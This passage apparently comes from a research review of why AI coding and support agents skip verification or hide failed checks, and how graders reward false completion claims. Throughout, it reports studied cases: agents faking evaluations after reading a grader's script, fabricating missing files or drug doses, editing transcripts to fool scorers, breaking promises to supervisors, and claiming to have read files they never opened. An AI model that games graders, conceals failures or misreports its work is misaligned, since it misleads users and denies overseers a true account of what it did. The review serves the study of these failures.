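*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared a judge that reads only the agent's answer with one that reads every step. At a simulated support desk, a written procedure requires the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty ones, each by inserting one fault into a correct run, such as a refund without the eligibility check.

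Both judges used the same 14-billion-parameter model. One saw the customer's request and the final reply, while the other saw all the steps and was told to check each one. For each judge, the table gives the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share it flagged of the correct runs that the faulty ones came from. The figures are from the main runs of August 2026.

| Inserted fault | Sees request and reply | Checks every step |
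|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that leave the reply unchanged | 0 | +1.00 |
| Agent stops early and sends a holding message | +0.66 | +0.96 |
| Reply contains an invented promise | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged the correct originals as often as it flagged each of the first four kinds of fault, since the replies were identical. Without the subtraction, its flag rates of 34 to 76% on those faults would make it look useful.

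One of those four kinds is a skipped check, so the first row bears directly on the argument. A grader that sees only the reply cannot reward an agent for confirming eligibility. The step-reading judge, which had a written procedure naming the required check, flagged every refund made without confirmation. But agents that build software rarely have a complete list of the tests they should run, and a grader without such a list may not notice a missing one.

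The judge's score depended on its instructions as well as on how much of the transcript it saw. In further runs in October, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only whether the reply was sound. Its score on the first four kinds of fault fell to +0.69.

Reading the steps did not make the judge compare the reply with them. It caught one of the four invented promises every time, but the other three in only one of 42 cases. In one case it approved a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no step had mentioned one.

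Mohammadi also had the same model run the support desk for 60 conversations. A rule-based program flagged 13 of them, and the step-reading judge passed 7 of those 13. In all seven, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. The sample is small and the model was judging its own work, but these replies are close to the false claims of completion that a training grader would need to catch.

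### Evidence for a visible-failure penalty

A rule in the written policy partly explains GPT-6 Sol's severity in customer service. The rule forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two agents in the conversations, broke it in every conversation and averaged 7.4 violations per successful retail conversation. The other agent, GPT-4o, averaged 0.5. The database test doesn't check for these violations because they don't affect the result.

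GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 successful conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cited the rule in 32% of its explanations. It also rejected 236 successful conversations by GPT-4o but never cited the rule for them. In retail, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when measured by the database, but 17.8 points higher when graded by GPT-6 Sol.

A grader that reads transcripts can therefore withhold reward from successful work because it sees a fault in the process. But Li worked out this explanation after seeing the results, and the judge was partly following its prompt, which called for checking whether the agent followed the policy. A breach of procedure also differs from a failed test, because an agent can avoid a breach by following the rule, whereas the easiest way to avoid a failed test may be not to run one.

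The support desk conversations give a weaker hint. The step-reading judge flagged 4 of the 47 that the rule-based program had passed, and in all 4 the agent had repeated a call. Looking something up twice can be a way to check it, but it can also be pointless.

Some training methods reward individual reasoning steps, so they can penalise errors made on the way to a right answer. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) gives each correct thought in a right solution a positive reward and each wrong thought an equal negative one. Both amounts grow as the model solves the problem more reliably. If the grader can recognise a wrong thought without help, this discourages making errors more than it discourages finding them.

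The incentive changes if the grader relies on the model being graded to point out its own error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes using a language model to label training data by finding later steps that explicitly revise an earlier one. The earlier step then gets no credit for the eventual success. This fixes a real mistake in the labels, since a wrong step should not count as right. However, a reward model trained on these labels might score a step lower if the graded model corrected it openly than if it corrected it without comment.

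*Beyond the First Error* (2025) instead labels a step that fixes an earlier mistake as correct, so finding and repairing an error earns credit even though the error itself does not. It notes that earlier labelling methods typically looked for the first error and missed useful reflection after it.

### Admissions of doubt

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of expressing doubt more directly, using five publicly available reward models, most of them close to the best at the time. The models scored the same answer to a question stated either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer significantly higher when it was stated directly. When only the right answer contained the doubt, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

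A good grader might reasonably prefer a confident right answer to a hesitant one, but not a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. A grader with the second preference resembles one that scores a false claim of completion higher than a report of failure. Language models used as judges had already shown the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers containing phrases that signal how sure the writer is, especially those that signal uncertainty.

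Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hesitant answers from direct ones, and removed it before computing the reward. The models then scored the direct answer higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and the hesitant answer higher where they could not. Their accuracy on a general test of reward models did not fall significantly.

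These experiments tested phrases of doubt in short answers, which differ from failed tests in a transcript. Searches found no experiment that adds an error, its discovery and its repair to an otherwise identical transcript. Such an experiment would directly measure the visible-failure penalty for repaired work. Even a small penalty could matter, because a hiding agent gains so little from checking under a lenient grader.

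Some evidence also suggests that the penalty is avoidable or absent. The judge built by Rosset and colleagues scores an agent's conduct separately from the result and does not deduct points for obstacles outside the agent's control. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for conduct, but one that gives up after a single failed attempt loses some. An early error also does not lower the marks for every later part of the task.

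*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that negative cues consistently lowered the scores that seven judge models gave, while most positive cues had little effect or also lowered scores. Only one positive cue, called "Refinement+", clearly raised them. If, as its name suggests, this cue marks an answer as revised, judges may sometimes reward evidence of repair.

### Human graders

Human graders can also reward claims they cannot assess. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model better at convincing people without making it better at its task. The study used programming problems and questions about long stories.

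A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes the set-up. In the story task, the reward model was given the question, two possible answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story, so it could score only how plausible the argument sounded. The trained model could not learn to answer correctly because its copy of the story was cut so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the necessary information.

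The critics reran one version of this experiment with a newer model and gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model learned so little, but only part of the original decline.

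This result fits the economic models of expert advice, because the same kind of reward model favoured right answers when it had the story as independent evidence.

The evidence about human evaluators remains unsettled. The critique on ICLR Blogposts did not repeat the study with them, and it accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In the programming task, the reward came from a program that ran the two easiest tests for each problem, and the model had to fit its answer into 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to inspect. If so, the length limit would have made the errors harder to see, rather than an attempt to persuade.

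## Skipping the check or hiding its result

An agent that earns reward by claiming completion can protect that reward by not looking for faults, or by looking, repairing what it can and misreporting the rest. In the checking model with a lenient grader, the agent does better by checking and hiding the failures if failed checks stay private, some faults can be repaired and checks take little effort. It does better by skipping the check if the grader sees the failures or the agent always reports honestly.

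### Honesty that depends on the grader

Hiding a check's result requires an agent that gives up honesty when a false claim earns more reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in models that OpenAI was training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from their post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, stray metadata revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

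When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a model that follows the developer's wishes. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader and the developer. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The difference in behaviour between the two copies measures how far the model follows the grader.

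In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. Documents in which the grader and another party have conflicting preferences remove this ambiguity. To test the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

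They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

To test honesty, the researchers compared the earliest and latest checkpoints. The documents described tasks that an agent could not complete within the rules, and stated whether the grader rewarded secretly breaking the rules or honestly admitting failure. In the test that followed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise.

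| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, but learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the model from breaking its promise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because both drew attention to promises and honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the effects of the two sets was also small early in training and large later.

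These results make the hiding policy more plausible because they suggest that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends heavily on what it thinks the grader rewards. However, they come from a single training run, and safety training might have changed them. The experiment also tested only honesty. The model already knew about its promise and had nothing to check, so the experiment cannot show whether it would also avoid tests that might bring bad news.

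### Agents that run into a failure

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied agents that ran into a failure without looking for it. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading, finding or downloading files, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. The users' requests did not encourage deception. GPT-5 judged the final replies and counted an agent as honest if it mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer really came from.

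| Problem | Concealment counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without mentioning it | 63% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answers without mentioning it | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the similar file without saying so | 54% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72% | 30–97.5% |
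| The file to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | about 60% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents also created the missing file themselves and presented it as the real one. They did this in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and in about 45% of the tasks with a nonexistent file. GPT-5 had the 0% rate in the last row, but it failed to report the download problem in 72.5% of the tasks without a download tool.

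In one log, an agent recorded that it had found no dose for a drug and then gave the user a specific dose. This resembles the hiding policy but may not be an example of it, because Guo and colleagues define deception as a mismatch between the agent's report and its record, whether or not the agent recognised the failure. They suggest that agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch because it arrives as ordinary text with no instructions about what to do next.

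Two later studies support that explanation. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a result, or an excuse for not giving one, 10–25% of the time, depending on the prompt. The clarity of the tool's failure signal mattered most, and agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. The rate reached 38% when the fault returned partial data, while faults that denied access tended to produce honest reports.

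Partial data looks usable until someone checks whether it is complete, so an agent that reports a result from it may have skipped the check rather than hidden what it found. Counting false reports without examining what the agent had seen would not distinguish between these two policies.

Guo and colleagues also found that the format and instructions of a request affected how often agents concealed failure. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to admit failure. Removing this requirement for three models reduced concealment from 88–95% to 48–73%. In a separate comparison, telling the same models to report problems and not to guess reduced it from 64–83% to 25–50%. Part of the concealment therefore depended on what kind of answer the request seemed to allow.

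### Skipped and faked steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes tasks that require checking. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as preparing data, training a small model on it and evaluating the result. A program searched the logs for six kinds of exploit. One kind, sequence manipulation, covers skipping a required verification step, forging a completion marker or inventing an intermediate result. It accounted for 31% of exploits, but Thaman did not count skipped verification separately.

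In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. The agent read the script that would check its submission and inferred that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the model. By faking the evaluation, the agent skipped a check on its own work and never learned how a trained model would have performed. It also reported a false result, so it combined the two policies.

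DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate in the benchmark, 13.9%, although it had come to use words such as "verify" and "check" more often during training with a correctness reward. A model can learn to re-examine its reasoning on mathematics problems and still fake an evaluation when it sees that nobody will repeat it. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model but mainly with supervised fine-tuning, had a rate of 0.6%. Thaman treats this as evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits, but the two models' training differed in other ways too.

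Exploits rose sharply when agents had to complete five steps in a row instead of four. Agents could check the first four steps themselves, but a hidden test judged the fifth. Thaman suggests that agents stopped checking the work they produced. In the checking model, a check is worth less when it cannot detect the relevant errors, which would also lead agents to check less. Difficulty may also contribute, since all 13 models used more exploits on harder versions of the tasks.

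Verifying each step, by having the test environment recompute intermediate results or require logs from a specified tool, reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.4%. Combining this with three other protections reduced it to 0.8%, while the share of successful tasks stayed at about 83%. These protections let the grader detect when a check is missing.

More visibility can also encourage an agent to falsify its record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. In the checking model, the grader sees what really happened. The model's prediction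 that agents skip checks when failures are visible therefore holds only if agents cannot edit the record.

### Whether honesty training could discourage looking

A developer who discovers hidden failures might train agents not to say things they know to be false. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that developers usually cannot read a system's beliefs precisely, so they would have to infer what an agent knew from its behaviour. The best evidence would often be a failed test in the transcript. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by not running the test, much as a seller can avoid a duty to disclose defects by not looking for them.

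In the checking model's worked example, hiding earns 0.008 more than skipping when the grader catches 20% of false claims and ignores failed checks. Suppose a separate honesty judge penalises only claims that a failed check contradicts. An average penalty of only about 0.04 for each hidden fault is enough to make skipping the better policy. A penalty above 0.8 makes honest reporting better than hiding, but honest checking still earns 0.16 less than skipping, so training would move the agent from hiding faults to not looking for them.

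The developer could instead penalise every false claim the grader detects, whether or not the agent knew it was false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that an agent rewarded for telling the truth does best by saying what it believes is most likely true, unless it learns to predict and exploit the evaluator's mistakes. The penalty also applies to false claims made carelessly, so the agent has a reason to check before making a claim. But the grader must be able to find faults without relying on the agent's own failed tests.

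Another reply is that developers can reward failure reports. If the grader penalised known falsehoods but was otherwise unchanged, a failure report would have to earn about 0.76 of the full reward before honest checking earned more than skipping the check. A reward that high could lead agents to give up on hard tasks, as happened with much smaller rewards in the maze experiment by Arora and colleagues. The reward for failure reports could be lower if unchecked claims earned less, or if the grader caught more false ones.

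Collecting the admission separately, as OpenAI did with its honesty reports, avoids this trade-off because an admission then doesn't reduce the main reward. This removes one reason for an agent to avoid checking its work, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to check, because an agent that skipped testing can honestly write "I did not test this" in the separate report.

Ordinary graders may penalise failure reports rather than reward them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* argues that a grader may rate a report that admits incomplete work below one that claims completeness, so training would penalise disclosure. The paper did not test this, but the judges Advani studied scored honest failures below false successes.

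The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded honest admissions of failure, which suggests that rewarding such admissions could reduce hiding. An explicit way to report failure can help even without a reward. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, adding one prompt sentence that named a failure state reduced dishonesty about tenfold.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Letting the models withdraw without submitting code made them much less likely to write code that satisfied the faulty test, but some still did.

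*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that fine-tuning agents for honesty reduced deception on its benchmark. The benchmark first uses a neutral question to confirm that an agent knows what a customer is entitled to, then gives the agent an incentive to deny it. Because the agent already has the relevant knowledge, the benchmark doesn't test whether it would avoid finding out.

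*Trilemma* (2026) comes closer to the possible shift, though it used a prompt instruction rather than training. Its agents had to choose between honesty, keeping a secret and getting the task they wanted. When they were told to be honest, the number that made false claims fell only from 30 to 28, but the number that acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, before sending it, fell from 21 to 12. The instruction seems to have changed the agents' reasoning about their claims more than the claims themselves.

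Those agents already had the information, so they did not avoid looking for it. They may have argued away their doubts, as most agents that recognised a claim as false did before making it, even without the instruction. A coding agent could similarly decide that a failed test was unreliable and say it had finished the task without thinking this was a lie. Penalising known falsehoods could encourage agents to reason this way as well as to run fewer tests. The numbers in *Trilemma* are small, and training might have a different effect from a prompt.

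### An experiment to separate the two policies

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same coding tasks under four graders. The graders would differ in whether they see failed checks and in whether an honest failure report earns nothing or most of the full reward. Graders that see failed checks would reject any completion claim that contradicts one. The table gives the expected rewards in the checking model's worked example, with failure reports worth 0 or 0.9.

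| Failed checks | Reward for a failure report | Skips the check | Checks and reports | Checks and hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.948 |
| Private | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.969 | 0.948 |
| Visible | 0 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Visible | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.969 | 0.78 |

If failure reports earn nothing, training should lead the model to hide its findings when they are private and to skip the check when they are visible. If reports earn 0.9, training should favor honest checking in both cases. In the top row, hiding earns only 0.008 more than skipping, a difference that would be hard to detect. Choosing tasks on which the model can repair 60% of the faults it finds, instead of 30%, would raise the difference to 0.026 without changing the predictions.

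The starting model would need to skip the check, report its result and hide its result each in a reasonable share of attempts, so that training can select among these behaviors. The researchers would plant known faults and record how often the agent ran a test that could reveal them, because a test that cannot fail should not count as a check. They would then compare each final message with the transcript and a hidden set of tests. They would count a false claim as hiding if it followed a failed test, and as skipping if the agent ran no relevant test. The logs would have to be kept out of the agent's reach.

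Two more copies of a model that has already learned to hide its failures could test the effect of honesty training. One would lose reward only for false claims that its own failed tests contradict, and the other for every false claim that the hidden tests expose. If penalising known falsehoods discourages checking, the second copy should keep testing, while the first should run fewer tests and make fewer claims that contradict its transcript, but leave at least as many faults undisclosed as before.

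## Unchecked work reported as complete in deployed agents

Comparing what commercial agents did with what they said they did can show how often they report unfinished or unchecked work as complete, but it can't show why they do it.

### Reviews of files the agents never opened

The most controlled comparison is OverclaimBench, which *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced in September 2026. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit (100 files), an infrastructure configuration review (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a mathematical proof check (240) and a plan for a software team's next period of work (519).

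All five tasks are feasible, unlike the tasks with broken tools that Guo and colleagues used. Each task's files fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompts ask the agent to say how it scoped its review, and they don't pressure it to hide anything.

The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their developers' own command-line programs and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

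A program used the results of the agents' tool calls to measure what they had read. It counted a file as touched if the agent, or a subagent (a helper agent it had started), received at least one line that appeared in no other file. One such line from a keyword search was enough, but the file's name alone was not. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review with the list of touched files and judged whether the agent had falsely claimed to have read everything, failed to mention the gap, or disclosed it.

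Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs they falsely claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% they did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% they disclosed it. Counting both false claims and omissions, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, or 54.6% of all runs.

In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 1 of 240 proofs but told the user that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true but misleading because it had opened only 136 of them. In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its review.

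| Model | Touched every file | False claim, among incomplete reviews | Misleading, among incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 85% |
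| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 96% |

In two thirds of its incomplete reviews, Grok-4.6 didn't mention that it hadn't read everything, so counting only explicit false claims would make it look like the most honest model by far. In its own incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything.

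The researchers ran the judge eight times on each incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or stayed silent. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the count of untouched files doesn't depend on the judge.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each folder. Agents that falsely claimed a full reading missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users. These comparisons mix tasks of different difficulty. For example, disclosure was more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to detect. In a more direct comparison of the effect of reading, agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had reached them and 1.8%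 when some or all of it had not.

These agents' job was to read the files. Checking their work would have meant comparing the files they had opened with the files in the folder, which takes little effort. OverclaimBench doesn't measure whether they did this, so the false claims it records can include both cases where the agent didn't check and cases where it knew it had missed files and hid that.

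Reading a file didn't guarantee that an agent checked it, either. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked it to sign off on the proof. When the model approved the proof, it described the step as if the file had stated it correctly. It also said every step had a justification, although the defective one had none. The researchers suggest the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of verifying the one on the page.

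The rates come from long, demanding reviews. The researchers designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent fixing a small bug may misreport its work much less often.

### The effect of requiring subagents

Dividing the reading among several agents is a natural remedy. The researchers tested this with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600.

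| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Requiring subagents reduced the total number of misleading reports by a third, because more reviews were complete. But when a review still had gaps, agents were less likely to disclose them. This does not necessarily mean the agents had become less honest. With subagents, they touched 97.3% of the files on average, so the remaining gaps were usually small and easy to overlook, and the main agent may not have known what a subagent had left out.

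A main agent skips a check when it repeats a subagent's claim without looking at the subagent's record. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model before release, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Complaints in real coding sessions

Benchmarks leave out the developer who reads the agent's report and tries to use the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers published between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from developers who agreed to have their command-line sessions logged publicly in early 2026.

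Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns between developer and agent, counting only those in which the developer objected to or corrected something in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read the sessions and proposed 29,896 breakdowns. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quoted evidence did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the status of its own work, usually by claiming too early that something was finished, working or ready. For example, an agent would say a test or deployment had succeeded, and the next turn would show that it had not. Only violations of a developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could belong to several categories.

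This percentage is a share of complaints, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, and some sessions contained more than one. The true number of false reports may be much higher, because developers who believe a false report have no reason to object, and those who notice the fault may fix it without mentioning it in the conversation.

In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint. It reported that it had met a condition the developer had set, despite visible evidence of a missing file or an unmet requirement. The agent could have corrected its report by looking at that evidence, so a lack of resource-intensive tests does not explain all of these false claims.

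Agents seldom corrected themselves in this data. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem without prompting in 2.99%, and only after the developer objected in 91.49%. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents check their work, because an agent that found and repaired an error before anyone complained would not have produced an episode.

The logs were least informative about causes. GPT-5.4 also labelled the cause of each episode, and for misreporting the label was "cannot determine" 48.17% of the time. A conversation can include the agent's claim and the user's complaint but not show the actual state of the project. The other labels, such as acting too early or failing to follow an instruction, describe the immediate mistake but not how the agent came to make that kind of mistake. They matched the experts' labels in only 72% of a sample.

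Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards may be part of the explanation. Rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. As evidence, they note that breakdowns became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

That trend only weakly supports the idea. Misreporting's share can grow simply because other problems are declining faster. Misreporting also made up more of the episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions grew in number over the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

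### What developers and evaluators report

AI companies can examine both an agent's behaviour and its training. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task in an automated audit. It did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall in the same audit.

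According to a vendor's summary of its system card (Digital Applied, 2026), Claude Fable 5, an earlier release, had a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full reading in 39% of its runs. The tests use different tasks and definitions of dishonesty, so a low rate on one does not guarantee a low rate on the other.

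Greenblatt gives two reasons to be cautious about a company's own scores. Companies work to improve their results on the measures they have, and the improvement may not carry over to other uses. A fixed set of tasks also gets easier as models improve, but in his experience models misreport most often on tasks near the limit of what they can do.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 card, from August 2025, attributes the o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This explanation carries more weight than an outsider's guess because OpenAI knew how it had graded o3. It supports the premise that real training graders reward false claims, but it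 doesn't establish that the same graders made o3 check its work less.

OpenAI responded by training models on tasks that they could not complete and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. A model may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it left a tedious one unfinished. But the result doesn't prove that the training failed, because the researchers did not test o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 without that training.

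METR's risk report of May 2026 also describes models that overclaim, including agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks. Under the checking model, one reason to expect this is that an agent gains less from finding a fault it is unlikely to repair. But agents also fail more often on hard tasks, so they have more failures to misreport, whatever their training rewarded.

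### Reluctance to test end to end

The observations most relevant to checking are also the least controlled. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research draws mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave them large, difficult tasks that were hard to check, and let them run unsupervised for long periods. He expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software.

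Greenblatt found that the agents did a surprisingly bad job of end-to-end testing, even when he explicitly asked for it. They preferred unit tests, which check a small piece of code in isolation, and chose ones they could be confident of passing. In the game maker, such an agent might test that a character's definition loads, but not whether the character moves when the player presses a key.

He guesses that failed tests often came with low reward in training. If so, the models may have learned to avoid test failures while still appearing to have tested their work well. He expects this to be strongest where a test might fail even though the work is correct, which agrees with the effect of false alarms in the checking model. Narrow tests rarely fail when the work is correct, but they also find few faults.

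Greenblatt says he is less confident in this observation. He also thinks part of the cause is poor engineering judgement about how to test a program by hand. An agent that doesn't know how to design a good end-to-end test would also fall back on unit tests, and would do badly when asked for more. His observations therefore fit both explanations.

Two other incidents in the post show the difference between skipping a check and hiding its result. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its tasks could run concurrently and stop partway through. The plan called for testing, but the agent did none. It added new functions beside the old ones, and the existing tests passed because the program still ran the old code. In the other incident, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw errors indicating that it had failed, but told Greenblatt the job was done.

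When Greenblatt asked the first agent whether it had carried out the restructuring, it said it had not. He found that agents usually admitted to incomplete work when he asked directly. They may have known all along that the work was incomplete, or they may have checked only because he asked.

He tried several countermeasures, and the agents found ways around many of them:

- Instructions to work thoroughly and resist stopping early. Agents often ignored them.
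- A checklist to complete before finishing. Agents fixed some of the problems it revealed, then hurried through the remaining steps.
- A separate reviewing agent. Agents answered its criticisms with excuses, such as time limits that did not exist.
- A program that let the agent stop only after it had output a sentence promising that it had completed the checklist. Agents sometimes output the sentence when it was false.

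Splitting the work into smaller tasks helped, as did having a fresh agent inspect the result and assign any missing work. Greenblatt estimates that measures tailored to a specific problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another. But with Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent too much time on unproductive steps. Reviewers often believed the worker's write-up, and they missed cheating more often when Greenblatt hadn't told them what kind to look for.

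An agent that recites a promise because a program requires it is doing what we would expect if training had rewarded it for appearing to check its work, but Greenblatt's experience can't confirm that training did so.

Readers of the post reported similar behaviour. One said that agents in the AI Village project had cheated in a hacking challenge by marking the tasks as completed. Another said that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a working test, then claimed the test had been failing before, and almost never checked whether it had. An AI company employee accepted much of Greenblatt's description but attributed the behaviour to learned habits rather than a deliberate strategy. A user who tried Opus 4.7, released a few days later, found it better at finishing whole tasks.

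Greenblatt also expected improvement. He thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be much smaller, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. The forecast covers tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work, and he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about how good the result is.

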